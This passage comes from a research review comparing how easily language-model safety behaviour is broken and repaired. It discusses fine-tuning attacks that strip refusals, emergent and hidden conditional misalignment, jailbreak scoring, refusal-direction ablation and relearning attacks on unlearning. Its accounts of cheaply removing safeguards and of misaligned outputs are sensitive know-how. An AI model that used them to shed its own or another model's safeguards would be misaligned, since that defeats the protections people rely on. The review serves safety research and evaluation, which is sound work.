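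*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also reports that just 50 safety examples restored a model's refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Some of the behaviour returned without retraining. After a smaller amount of harmless fine-tuning, adding a fixed prefix lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The prefix contained no new knowledge about safety, so the models must still have had much of what they needed to refuse.

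*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) shows that lost safety training isn't always easy to restore, and that the difficulty can depend on how it was lost. The researchers misaligned models with several fine-tuning methods, then tried to realign them with several more. Most of the repairs had limited effect, and one lowered a Llama 3.1 model's average score on useful tasks from 77.5 to 55.8. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, worked best for Llama, but not on models misaligned by some of the most common methods.

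### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

In the attacks above, harmful training made models answer harmful requests. Training can also affect behaviour far outside its subject, as when Herbster and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with financial advice. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

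*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of insecure code, and with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it isn't just a loss of refusals. The researchers link it to internal features that represent unpleasant characters.

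They then tried to reverse the damage from insecure code. They measured misalignment as the share of malicious or unethical answers to 44 test questions. After 35 training steps on secure code, about 120 examples by their count, this share fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, even though the original damage had nothing to do with health.

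A longer list of tests showed a less complete recovery. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original subject reverses the damage more fully, while training in a different subject mainly stops it from spreading to other subjects. They warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

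Later studies have found similar recoveries in other models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of realignment data in three open models. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not the repair data matched the source of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a Qwen2.5-14B model realigned within 40 examples. Its apparent resistance to a second attempt to misalign it disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between the datasets. They concluded that both the misalignment and its repair are superficial and depend heavily on the data.

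Fine-tuning seems to repair this damage better than steering does. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering left more than half of the misaligned answers in place. But steering with individual features worked better in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Strengthening one feature in an aligned model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from the study's harmful fine-tuning. Weakening a feature in a misaligned model could reduce the share of misaligned answers to about 1%.

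The best features for breaking a model weren't always good for repairing it. In two of the four models, weakening the feature that induced the most misalignment did not consistently remove misalignment across types of damage. A feature that can cause misbehaviour may not be what caused it in a particular model, in which case weakening that feature leaves the real cause in place.

Avoiding the damage may take even less effort than repairing it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but stopping at step 8 preserved both its alignment and its performance on the coding task. In some other cases, training had to stop after 75% to 87% of the progress on the task to keep the model aligned.

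### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 0.41% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. The remaining problem is small and appeared mostly on two of the eight questions, but the original model didn't have it at all.

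Mixing the harmful and harmless data left much more misalignment hidden. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the Python instruction raised the rate to 22.3%. Training on the harmless data afterwards therefore worked much better than mixing it with the harmful data, at least with this many examples.

Even harmless training can have side effects that don't show up in alignment scores. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play 100 different characters and answer the same moral questions repeatedly. Training on insecure code reduced the consistency of each character's answers by 75% on average across four models. Training on secure code reduced it by 60%, even though GPT-4o's alignment score rose slightly. They trained the two versions separately and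 didn't try to repair the insecure-code models with secure code. But secure code worked best in Wang and colleagues' repair, so a model repaired with it may regain its good behaviour without returning to its earlier state.

### What the damage and the repair cost

The table compares the number of training examples used to remove safety training with the number used to restore it. The scores for Zhang and colleagues are attack success rates, and those for Wang and colleagues are misalignment scores.

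| Study and model | Damage | Score before and after damage | Repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% → 95.5% | 1 refusal, 10 passes | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% → 98.5% | 1 refusal, 10 passes | 16.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% → 98.8% | 1 refusal, 10 passes | 10.0% |
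| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6,000 insecure-code examples | broadly misaligned | about 120 secure-code examples | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6,000 insecure-code examples | broadly misaligned | about 120 health examples | 0.5% |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks*, chat model | 5,000 harmless examples | refusals weakened | 50 safety examples | refusals restored |

In every row, repair used between 1% and about 2% as many examples as damage. That exaggerates the difference, because the researchers looked for the smallest repair but not for the smallest attack. Zhang and colleagues chose their one refusal from 256 candidates but did not search for the single most damaging example. They cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples, costing under 20 cents, were enough to break a GPT model's refusals. The 6,000 insecure-code examples were a ready-made dataset, and *Overtrained, Not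 Misaligned* suggests that much of such training can happen before a model becomes misaligned.

These repairs are probably easy partly because harmful fine-tuning seems to leave a model's ability to recognise harm largely intact. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a probe set before the damage and left unchanged could still separate harmful prompts from benign ones afterwards. The repair then has to reconnect that recognition to a refusal, and roughly the same change works for every case, as with honesty steering.

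The earlier safety training may also leave a trace that speeds up the repair, as in Huang and colleagues' third stage. Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't show how much this contributed, because every model they repaired had been safe shortly before. The missing control is a model that follows instructions but has never had safety training, such as the version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues used. If training on the same single refusal barely changed how often that model answered harmful requests, one example would have been enough for the repair mainly because some safety training survived the damage. If the rate fell to zero there too, refusal would be easy to teach even without earlier safety training.

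## How much of the difference comes from measurement

Differences in scoring can make breaking a network's behaviour look easier than repairing it even when the two are equally hard, though some can make repair look easier.

### Any wrong answer against one right answer

Suppose a change scrambles an image classifier so that each of its 1,000 labels becomes equally likely. The change removes the original label 99.9% of the time, because any of the 999 other labels counts as a removal, but it produces any particular one of those labels only 0.1% of the time.

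Someone who can choose changes to produce a particular result does much better. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, which makes it like most breaks, while a targeted attack is like most repairs because the classifier has to give a label chosen in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) searched for the smallest alterations that would fool a classifier with 1,000 labels. Every attack in the table worked on every image.

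| Measure of the alteration | Any wrong label | A random label | The least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Largest change to one pixel | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The same classifier can show a small or very large gap between causing any error and causing a specific one, depending on how researchers measure the size of a change. By overall distance, making the classifier choose a random label required a change three times as large as making it choose any wrong label at all, and making it choose the least likely label required one about seven times as large. By number of pixels changed, the ratios were about 9 and 108. By the largest change to a single pixel, they were only about 1.5 and 2.5.

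*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in classifiers chosen for their resistance to attack. To fool the classifiers on 90% of images, targeted attacks needed about 1.5 to 2 times the distance of untargeted ones on average, and 1.7 to 2.5 times for the hardest label. The paper reports mean squared errors, so these ratios use their square roots, which are proportional to distance.

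They also prove that this extra cost becomes negligible for large enough images. If every label covers at least a share *V* of all possible images, reaching a chosen label takes roughly

√(ln(1/*V*) / *π*)

of extra distance. For *V* = 1/1,000 this is about 1.5, however many pixels the image has. But the proof assumes that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images, and the researchers' own measurements show that real images cluster tightly. In practice, the relative gap was smaller for the largest images than for the smallest on two datasets, but slightly larger on the third.

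These figures are for images, not activations, so they give only a rough sense of scale. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, restoring most refusals took a push four times as large as stopping the answers did. Attacks on images need a similar increase when the target is more specific. A moderate difference in distance can also look like a total difference in success if researchers test only one strength, and it is enough for one direction but slightly too weak for the other.

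### Answers that change at random

An intervention can also seem to break more than it repairs because of how often the model gives each answer. Suppose an intervention makes a model ignore the message and report a hazard with probability *p*. It then corrects a share *p* of the missed hazards and loses a share 1 − *p* of the correct detections. With *p* = 0.3, it corrects 30% of the misses and loses 70% of the correct detections. With *p* = 0.7, it corrects 70% and loses 30%, so the same kind of intervention looks like a good repair.

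One control in *Interpretability without actionability* comes close to this. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the detections. With *p* = 0.31, the formula predicts a loss of 69%, or about 33 of the 47 detections. The actual loss was 29, and chance could easily produce that difference.

A better description is that an intervention redraws only a share *r* of the verdicts and leaves the rest unchanged. If each redrawn verdict has probability *p* of being a detection, the intervention corrects *r* × *p* of the misses and loses *r* × (1 − *p*) of the detections, so the two rates add up to *r*. The estimates below apply this to three of the study's interventions.

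| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Share redrawn (*r*) | Chance of "hazard" (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts switched off | 31% | 62% | 92% | 33% |
| Hazard concepts switched off | 20% | 53% | 73% | 27% |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 22% | 51% | 73% | 30% |

Two unknowns can always match two numbers, so the match alone is not evidence. The value of *p* is more informative, because it is fairly close to 36%, the rate at which the undisturbed model detected hazards in this set. The interventions aimed at hazards changed fewer verdicts than the random one, but the changed verdicts were no better.

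The same arithmetic shows what a net gain means. If a model originally detects a share *d* of *N* hazards, the corrections minus the losses come to

*N* × *r* × (*p* − *d*).

This is positive whenever the redrawn verdicts contain more alarms than the old ones, even if the model raises those alarms regardless of the message.

Base rates also weaken an apparent example of easier breaking. A strong push in a random direction corrected 3 misses and spoiled 9 detections. If the push had only redrawn some verdicts at the model's usual rate, we would expect as many corrections as losses. But with only 12 changed answers, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 9 would happen about one time in seven.

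### Thresholds, floors and ceilings

The choice of score can make breaking look easier than repairing even when both move the model equally far. In an invented example, a model chooses between two answers, and the right answer's logit is 1 above the wrong answer's in the clean run and 5 below it in the corrupted run. If each intervention moves this difference by 2, the break lowers it from 1 to −1 and the repair raises it from −5 to −3. Only the break changes the model's answer, so only the break changes its accuracy.

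| Score | Breaking the clean run | Repairing the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +1 → −1 | −5 → −3 |
| Probability of the right answer | 73% → 27% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| Top answer | right → wrong | wrong → wrong |

The two effects are equal when measured by logit difference, but the break is about 11 times as large when measured by probability. When measured by top answer, the break succeeds completely and the repair does nothing. If the starting values were +5 and −1 instead, the repair would have the same advantage. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

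Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, carried out the first systematic study of how such choices affect patching. They tested only denoising. One of their scores is the normalised recovery

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

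Measuring probability instead of the logit difference hid some components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the task with Mary and John. After the researchers changed the repeated name, the model gave the original right answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head stood out. The logit difference still revealed both heads because it can keep falling when the probability is already near zero. Probability also can't rise above 1, so it hides improvement in a run that is already right.

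The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, such as the name of a landmark, and restored activations at different tokens. In one version of the test, restoring the last token of the subject had 1.74 times as much effect as restoring the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times as much when measured by logit difference.

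Recovery scores also depend on how researchers break the behaviour. Restoring one group of heads gave a normalised recovery of 1.04 after Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, but only 0.49 after they added random noise to the name's vector. The output of the restored heads affects which name later heads copy, and the noise had disturbed those later heads as well. A low recovery score can therefore reflect broader damage rather than a behaviour that is inherently harder to restore.

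Damage to a model can also raise its score. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, disturbed either the early or the late layers of language models and tested how well the models predicted the token three places ahead in maths solutions and in encyclopedia articles. Disturbing the late layers raised accuracy on blank spaces in the maths solutions from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The disturbed models predicted a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the solutions, whatever token was due. Because these solutions contain many spaces, many of those predictions were correct even though the models hadn't become better at maths.

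This distorted the comparison the experiment was meant to make. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overall score was +0.025, which seemed to show that early layers matter more for maths. Without the spaces it was −0.025, and the sign also reversed in the other two models that Li and colleagues broke down this way. A continuous score supported the same diagnosis, so avoiding thresholds would not have fixed the problem. Li and colleagues recommend reporting each type of target separately and recomputing the total with the same mix of targets for both texts.

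### Output that only looks like success

Studies of refusal often use an automatic judge to decide whether a model has answered a harmful request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the judge. One jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) translated requests into languages with little training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, a judge based on refusal wording counted 144 successes (96%), a fine-tuned judge counted 94 (63%), and a third judge counted 4 (2.7%). The jailbreak ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. In one model, 31 of 50 responses just translated the request back into English, which avoids refusing but doesn't answer the request.

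Large effects can remain when the evaluator changes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic evaluators with human labels. All eight scored removing a model's refusal direction as far more effective than GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Smaller differences depended more on the evaluator. Human labels showed little difference between two Llama models under GCG, but one evaluator rated the older model more vulnerable and another rated it less vulnerable. The second evaluator marked 34 of the newer model's responses as successes when humans had not, and 32 of those looked like refusals.

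*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, found that the rates three judges gave for the same stored responses differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed mainly about half-finished code. But differences between conditions went in the same direction under all three, so comparisons that use one judge throughout are more reliable than the absolute rates that judge gives.

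Incoherent text is sometimes only a small part of the problem. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, human raters found almost all the responses coherent. They disagreed with the main judge on 5 of the 97 items they checked, and each time the judge had counted a safe response as a successful attack. Such errors make refusal look slightly easier to break and its repair slightly less complete.

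A coherent answer may still be useless, so a stricter test would count a break only if the model kept its skill. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can do so. Removing refusals from a Llama model raised its attack success rate from 14.5% to 55.5%, but lowered the quality of its translations by at most 0.09 points on a five-point scale. This break would therefore pass the stricter test on translation, though translation quality is only indirect evidence of whether the model's answers to harmful requests are accurate.

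Repairs can benefit from lenient scoring in the same way. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model had given a harmful answer, then used steering to restore refusal. They also tested 19 rewordings of each harmful request and 10 harmless requests that shared its structure or some of its words. The table shows results for two models under AST, which always adds a refusal direction, and AlphaSteer, which is designed to leave harmless requests unaffected.

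| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused | Change in exam score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, no steering | 40.1% | 98.6% | – |
| Qwen 3B, AST | 95.6% | 66.8% | −20.8 |
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | −4.9 |
| Llama 8B, no steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Llama 8B, AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 |
| Llama 8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 |

AST is the better repair in both models if we count only refusals of harmful requests. But it also made Llama refuse more than half of the harmless requests, so it is hard to call that repair successful. AlphaSteer did much better in Qwen, which suggests that selective repair is possible but depends on the model.

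A general exam can miss this damage. With a third method, Llama's exam score fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless requests it refused rose by 26.3 points. Stricter scoring can expose failures in both breaking and repairing, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the gap between them.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test would specify both outcomes equally precisely. Researchers could compare stopping an answer with stopping a refusal, or producing a particular answer with producing a particular refusal, but not stopping one with producing the other. The choice between stopping and producing can reverse the result. In *Broken Symmetry*, patching one late position produced answers more reliably than refusals, but it also stopped answers more reliably than refusals.

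The changes used to break and restore a behaviour should also be the same size, with equal effort spent searching for each. Varying the strength and reporting the smallest change that breaks the behaviour and the smallest that restores it would be better than testing one strength. Random changes of the same size and a rerun with no change would show how many answers flip anyway. The triage study included part of this. At strength 5, its steering direction had a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction had a net loss of 6.

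Researchers also need both a continuous score and a check of what the model outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, the sets of connections thought to produce a behaviour. The usual test replaces signals outside the circuit and measures how closely the output probabilities match the intact model's. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit that scored better on this test reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

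Replacing the outside signals changes the circuit's inputs, which is part of the problem. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent misrankings and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the intact model's signals. The choice of replacement also matters. In a separate test on comparing years, the share of misranked pairs was 4.4% when they used activations from another prompt and 53.4% when they used zeros. A fair comparison should therefore avoid zeros when activations from a matched prompt are available.

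Finally, the test should measure the side effects of both breaking and restoring a behaviour. Canesse and colleagues used harmless requests to measure them for restored refusals. For a break, the test would check whether a model that no longer refuses still answers accurately and behaves normally elsewhere.

None of the main comparisons meets all these conditions, but some meet several:

| Reported difference | Controls already in place | What is still missing |
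|---|---|---|
| In GPT-2 small, some heads have more effect when restored and others when corrupted | Same heads, prompts and size of change; continuous score | Side effects on other behaviour |
| Refusals are harder to restore than answers are to release | Same positions; patches between right and wrong letters work both ways | Equally specific outputs; side effects |
| Aphasia-like speech is easier to cause than normal speech is to restore | Random directions; matched sizes for the repair attempts | Equal search effort; equally specific outputs |
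| Unlearned knowledge returns quickly | Continuous score; a model that never learned the material | Equal effort for removal and return |
| One refusal restores lost safety training | Tests of ordinary tasks | An equal search for the smallest attack; harmless requests that sound dangerous |

The result for individual heads, that repair works better on some and breaking on others, has held up under the most relevant controls. Scoring can't easily explain that pattern, because the researchers used the same prompts and score for every head. The result for refusals is less certain, because a refusal and a single letter aren't equally specific outputs.

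## What the structure of networks explains

AND and OR gates can explain why some attention heads have more effect when restored and others when corrupted, but they explain little about why a whole behaviour, such as refusal, can be so easy to lose and sometimes just as easy to restore. Three other explanations concern the internal states a model can reach, how steeply its loss rises in different directions, and which behaviours remain in its weights after training has replaced them.

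### States that no prompt produces

A model accepts only a finite number of prompts, because its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Together these points take up none of the space's volume, just as points on a page cover none of its area. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under their assumptions, a steered activation has zero probability of matching any of these points.

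The proof compares the steered activation on one prompt with the ordinary activation on another. Let *v* be the steering vector and *g* the squared distance between the two:

*g* = ‖ordinary activation on prompt 2 − (activation on prompt 1 + *v*)‖².

The two coincide only if *g* is zero. Transformers built from smooth functions are real-analytic in their weights, meaning a power series describes them exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So to show that *g* is almost never zero, it is enough to find one choice of weights and steering vector for which it isn't. Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation without steering, so such a choice exists.

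Real steering vectors aren't random, so Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to vectors computed as the difference between two averages. They also prove that when a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the match almost certainly ends at the next.

One algorithm searches the vocabulary, token by token, for the prompt behind a given activation. In tests on three small models, it recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on every steered one. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and running the model on them gave the unsteered answer.

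Almost any push will therefore move a network out of its set of ordinary states, but returning it to a particular state takes one exact vector. Someone who knows the original push can subtract it, but anyone else has no realistic chance of guessing it.

But the theorem does little to explain why repairs fail, because it doesn't account for how far a steered state is from ordinary ones. Even a push a billionth of the usual length leaves the set of ordinary states, yet the model would almost certainly write the same text. A repair also only needs to restore a behaviour, not an exact state, and many nearby states lead to the same next token. The theorem also applies equally to steering that ends refusals and steering that restores them. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states can come to ordinary ones, and their proof doesn't cover the rounding in low-precision models.

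One experiment shows that very different activations can produce similar behaviour. Long prompts full of examples eventually made a small Llama model stop refusing, as steering did. But the more examples the prompt contained, the further the model's activations were from those produced by steering.

A more useful version of the idea is that repairs fail when they push activations too far from their normal range. This fits the recurrent network that wrote coherent text when researchers used the affine method instead of zeroing its refusal direction. It also fits the models that returned to the subject while steering continued, since they recovered without returning to an ordinary state. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten steering strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, recovery was most common at a moderate strength, and the strongest steering produced repetitive text. However, even at the best strength,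 the recovery rate was 1.0%, or roughly two of about 226 responses.

This version would be less plausible if equally large changes to the activations garbled the text equally often, whether or not they kept the activations near their normal range.

### Steep and flat directions

Another explanation concerns the weights. Near a well-trained state, the loss on safety examples is roughly

loss = ½ × (*λ*₁*δ*₁² + *λ*₂*δ*₂² + …),

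where *δ*ᵢ is how far the weights have moved along direction *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises along it. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in all the others. A step of length 0.1 along the steep direction raises the loss by 0.5. A step of the same length in a random direction raises it by only 0.0000005 on average, because hardly any of the step lies along the steep direction.

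Fine-tuning on an unrelated task often damages safety, although by this reasoning it almost never should. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training may start along flat directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss then bends its path towards steep ones.

A network with two weights, *x* and *y*, illustrates the argument (the example is original to this report). The safety loss is 50*y*², which is steep in *y* and flat in *x*. The new task's loss is −*x* − *xy*, and both weights start at 0. At first, training on the new task increases only *x*, which doesn't change the safety loss. But as *x* grows, training also starts to increase *y*. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about *t*²/2, so the safety loss is about 12.5*t*⁴.

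| Training time | *x* | *y* | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.329 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16. Springer and colleagues prove that early damage grows at least this fast whenever the new task bends the path in this way. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

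Their experiments test only part of the theory. The curvature of the safety loss was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. After ordinary fine-tuning, the weight changes from training on bad medical and financial advice overlapped more with those directions than those from training on maths problems. But the overlap didn't clearly predict harm after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that limits how the weights can change. Measuring how the path bends would have taken too much compute, so the fourth-power law remains untested in language models.

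### Safety basins

In earlier work, *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four chat models in random directions. Small changes, within what they called a "safety basin", left refusals intact, but beyond a certain distance the models suddenly stopped refusing. General ability declined more gradually from the start. The sudden drop in refusals may partly be a threshold effect, because the test only checked for refusal words.

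Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights. But the loss rose sharply in the worst directions, and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly along those directions. A safe region can therefore look wide in random directions and still be very narrow in a few others.

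A break in a network's behaviour can be fragile too. Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to a model's weights made many known jailbreak prompts fail. The prompts had been tuned to one exact set of weights, so almost any change to the weights could stop them from working, much as random directions undid the aphasia-like lesions.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* measured curvature in a safety-trained model before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The curvature of the safety loss in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with only about 1.2-fold for a model trained on science questions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning sharpened the part of the network that turns a recognised harm into a refusal.

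The loss of refusals could have partly caused the sharpening, instead of resulting from it. The researchers estimated curvature from the squared slope of the log-probability of a refusal. When a model is nearly certain to refuse, that slope is close to zero, so the estimate is small whatever the shape of the loss function further away, and it grows once the model becomes less certain. This may also help explain why safety training had lowered the estimate about a hundredfold in most layers. But it doesn't explain why the estimate kept falling in the middle layers after fine-tuning while it rose in the last ones.

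Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal score, and the reverse copy made the safe model favour compliance. But a model computes its next token almost directly from the last layer's output, so copying that output nearly amounts to copying the answer. The copy would work in both directions wherever the fault lay, so these results don't show that the fault is in the last layer.

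### Why steepness doesn't favour breaking

Steepness explains why a small change can break a behaviour, but it also allows a small change to repair it, because the step back along a steep direction is exactly as long as the step that caused the damage.

Finding the direction that restores safety may also be easy. In the two-weight example, *y* is 0.081 at the end of training, so the slope of the safety loss is 8.1 along *y* and zero along *x*. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 returns *y* to 0 and leaves *x*, the new skill, unchanged. This resembles the experiment in which a single refusal restored a Llama model's safety without affecting its new skill at summarising. Repair would be much harder without any safety examples, since a random step in a large network would barely move the weights in the right direction.

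Some evidence suggests that avoiding steep regions protects safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of one safety-trained Llama model from 0 to 59.6%. The rate rose only to 42.1% with a training method that favours flatter regions, and to 11.0% with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 67.6%, 49.4% and 31.2%, respectively. But LoRA also restricts the weight changes in other ways, so its advantage isn't necessarily due to avoiding steep regions.

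If weight changes of the same size did as much harm along flat directions as along steep ones, that would be clear evidence against the explanation. The harm would need to be measured by how often the model refuses as well as by its loss.

### Behaviours the weights still hold

The stored-alternatives hypothesis is that training often leaves old behaviours in the weights and mainly changes which one the model uses. Returning to a stored behaviour, good or bad, should then be easy. Elasticity is the narrower claim that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour.

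Evidence from damaged safety training fits this hypothesis. *When Safety Routing Breaks* converted the activations after each layer into scores for words that begin a refusal or a compliant answer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. When fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had caused the damage, ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to zero.

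Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, provide more direct evidence that old knowledge survives. They made Llama-3.1-8B forget facts about cybersecurity, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The dataset had been divided so that the two groups shared as little information as possible. Unlearning with RMU lowered accuracy on the test facts from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. Retraining therefore recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy, although the retraining data left out the test facts.

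To see why, Xiao and colleagues split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the change in the minor components.

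In their simplified theory, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

1 − exp(−*c* × *σ*² × *T*),

where *σ*² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only 3% of the change in the second. The theory also predicts that unlearning changes the first component more, so the same property makes a change both easy to make and easy to undo.

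They used this idea to design a method that ignores the dominant components while unlearning. Adding it to RMU alone barely helped, and accuracy still returned to 53.9% after relearning. Adding it to a stronger combination of methods helped more, lowering accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Ignoring the same number of middle components left accuracy at 36.9%, and ignoring random ones left it at 37.6%, so the improvement depends on which components are ignored.

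Xiao and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 5.7 points during relearning with their method, compared with more than 17 points in these two controls. This comparison overstates the benefit because the controls started at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so random guessing alone would have produced part of their rise. The difference of five or six points in final accuracy is a fairer measure.

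### A bad character already in the model

Emergent misalignment may also draw on something already in the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Because the answers were identical, the differences reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including medicine and code, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of the difference, which together define a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

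Nadaf then combined what they shared and tested whether it affected behaviour:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace strengthened in the original model, no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

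The original model therefore already had what it needed to give coherent, broadly misaligned answers. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount produced no such answers.

Removing the persona subspace after fine-tuning was much less effective, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment. This is consistent with breaking being easier than repairing, but the two interventions weren't equally strong. Nadaf could keep increasing the strength when adding the subspace, but removal can go no further once the activations have no component left in it. Fine-tuning on good data has repaired similar damage almost completely in other models, so the low figure may reflect the limits of removal more than the difficulty of repair in general.

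Editing the weights after training also failed. One edit was meant to stop parts of the network from writing to the persona subspace. But the misalignment returned when Nadaf added the same dose as before the edit, and about 97% of the relevant activity was back in the subspace the edit had cleared. Nadaf did not try editing the weight directions where the harmful fine-tuning was most concentrated, so a better-targeted edit might still work.

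Removing the subspace during training had a serious drawback, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data. The intervention might have removed the ability to play any bad character, not just misalignment. The study also used only one model, which had already been through instruction training, so it can't show whether the subspace came from pretraining or from the later training that taught the model to be an assistant.

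Nadaf also found that the loss was about seven times as steep along the weight directions shared by several misaligned models as along random ones, so unusual flatness in those directions doesn't explain why misalignment spreads easily. However, Nadaf didn't measure how closely these weight directions correspond to the subspace in the activations.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

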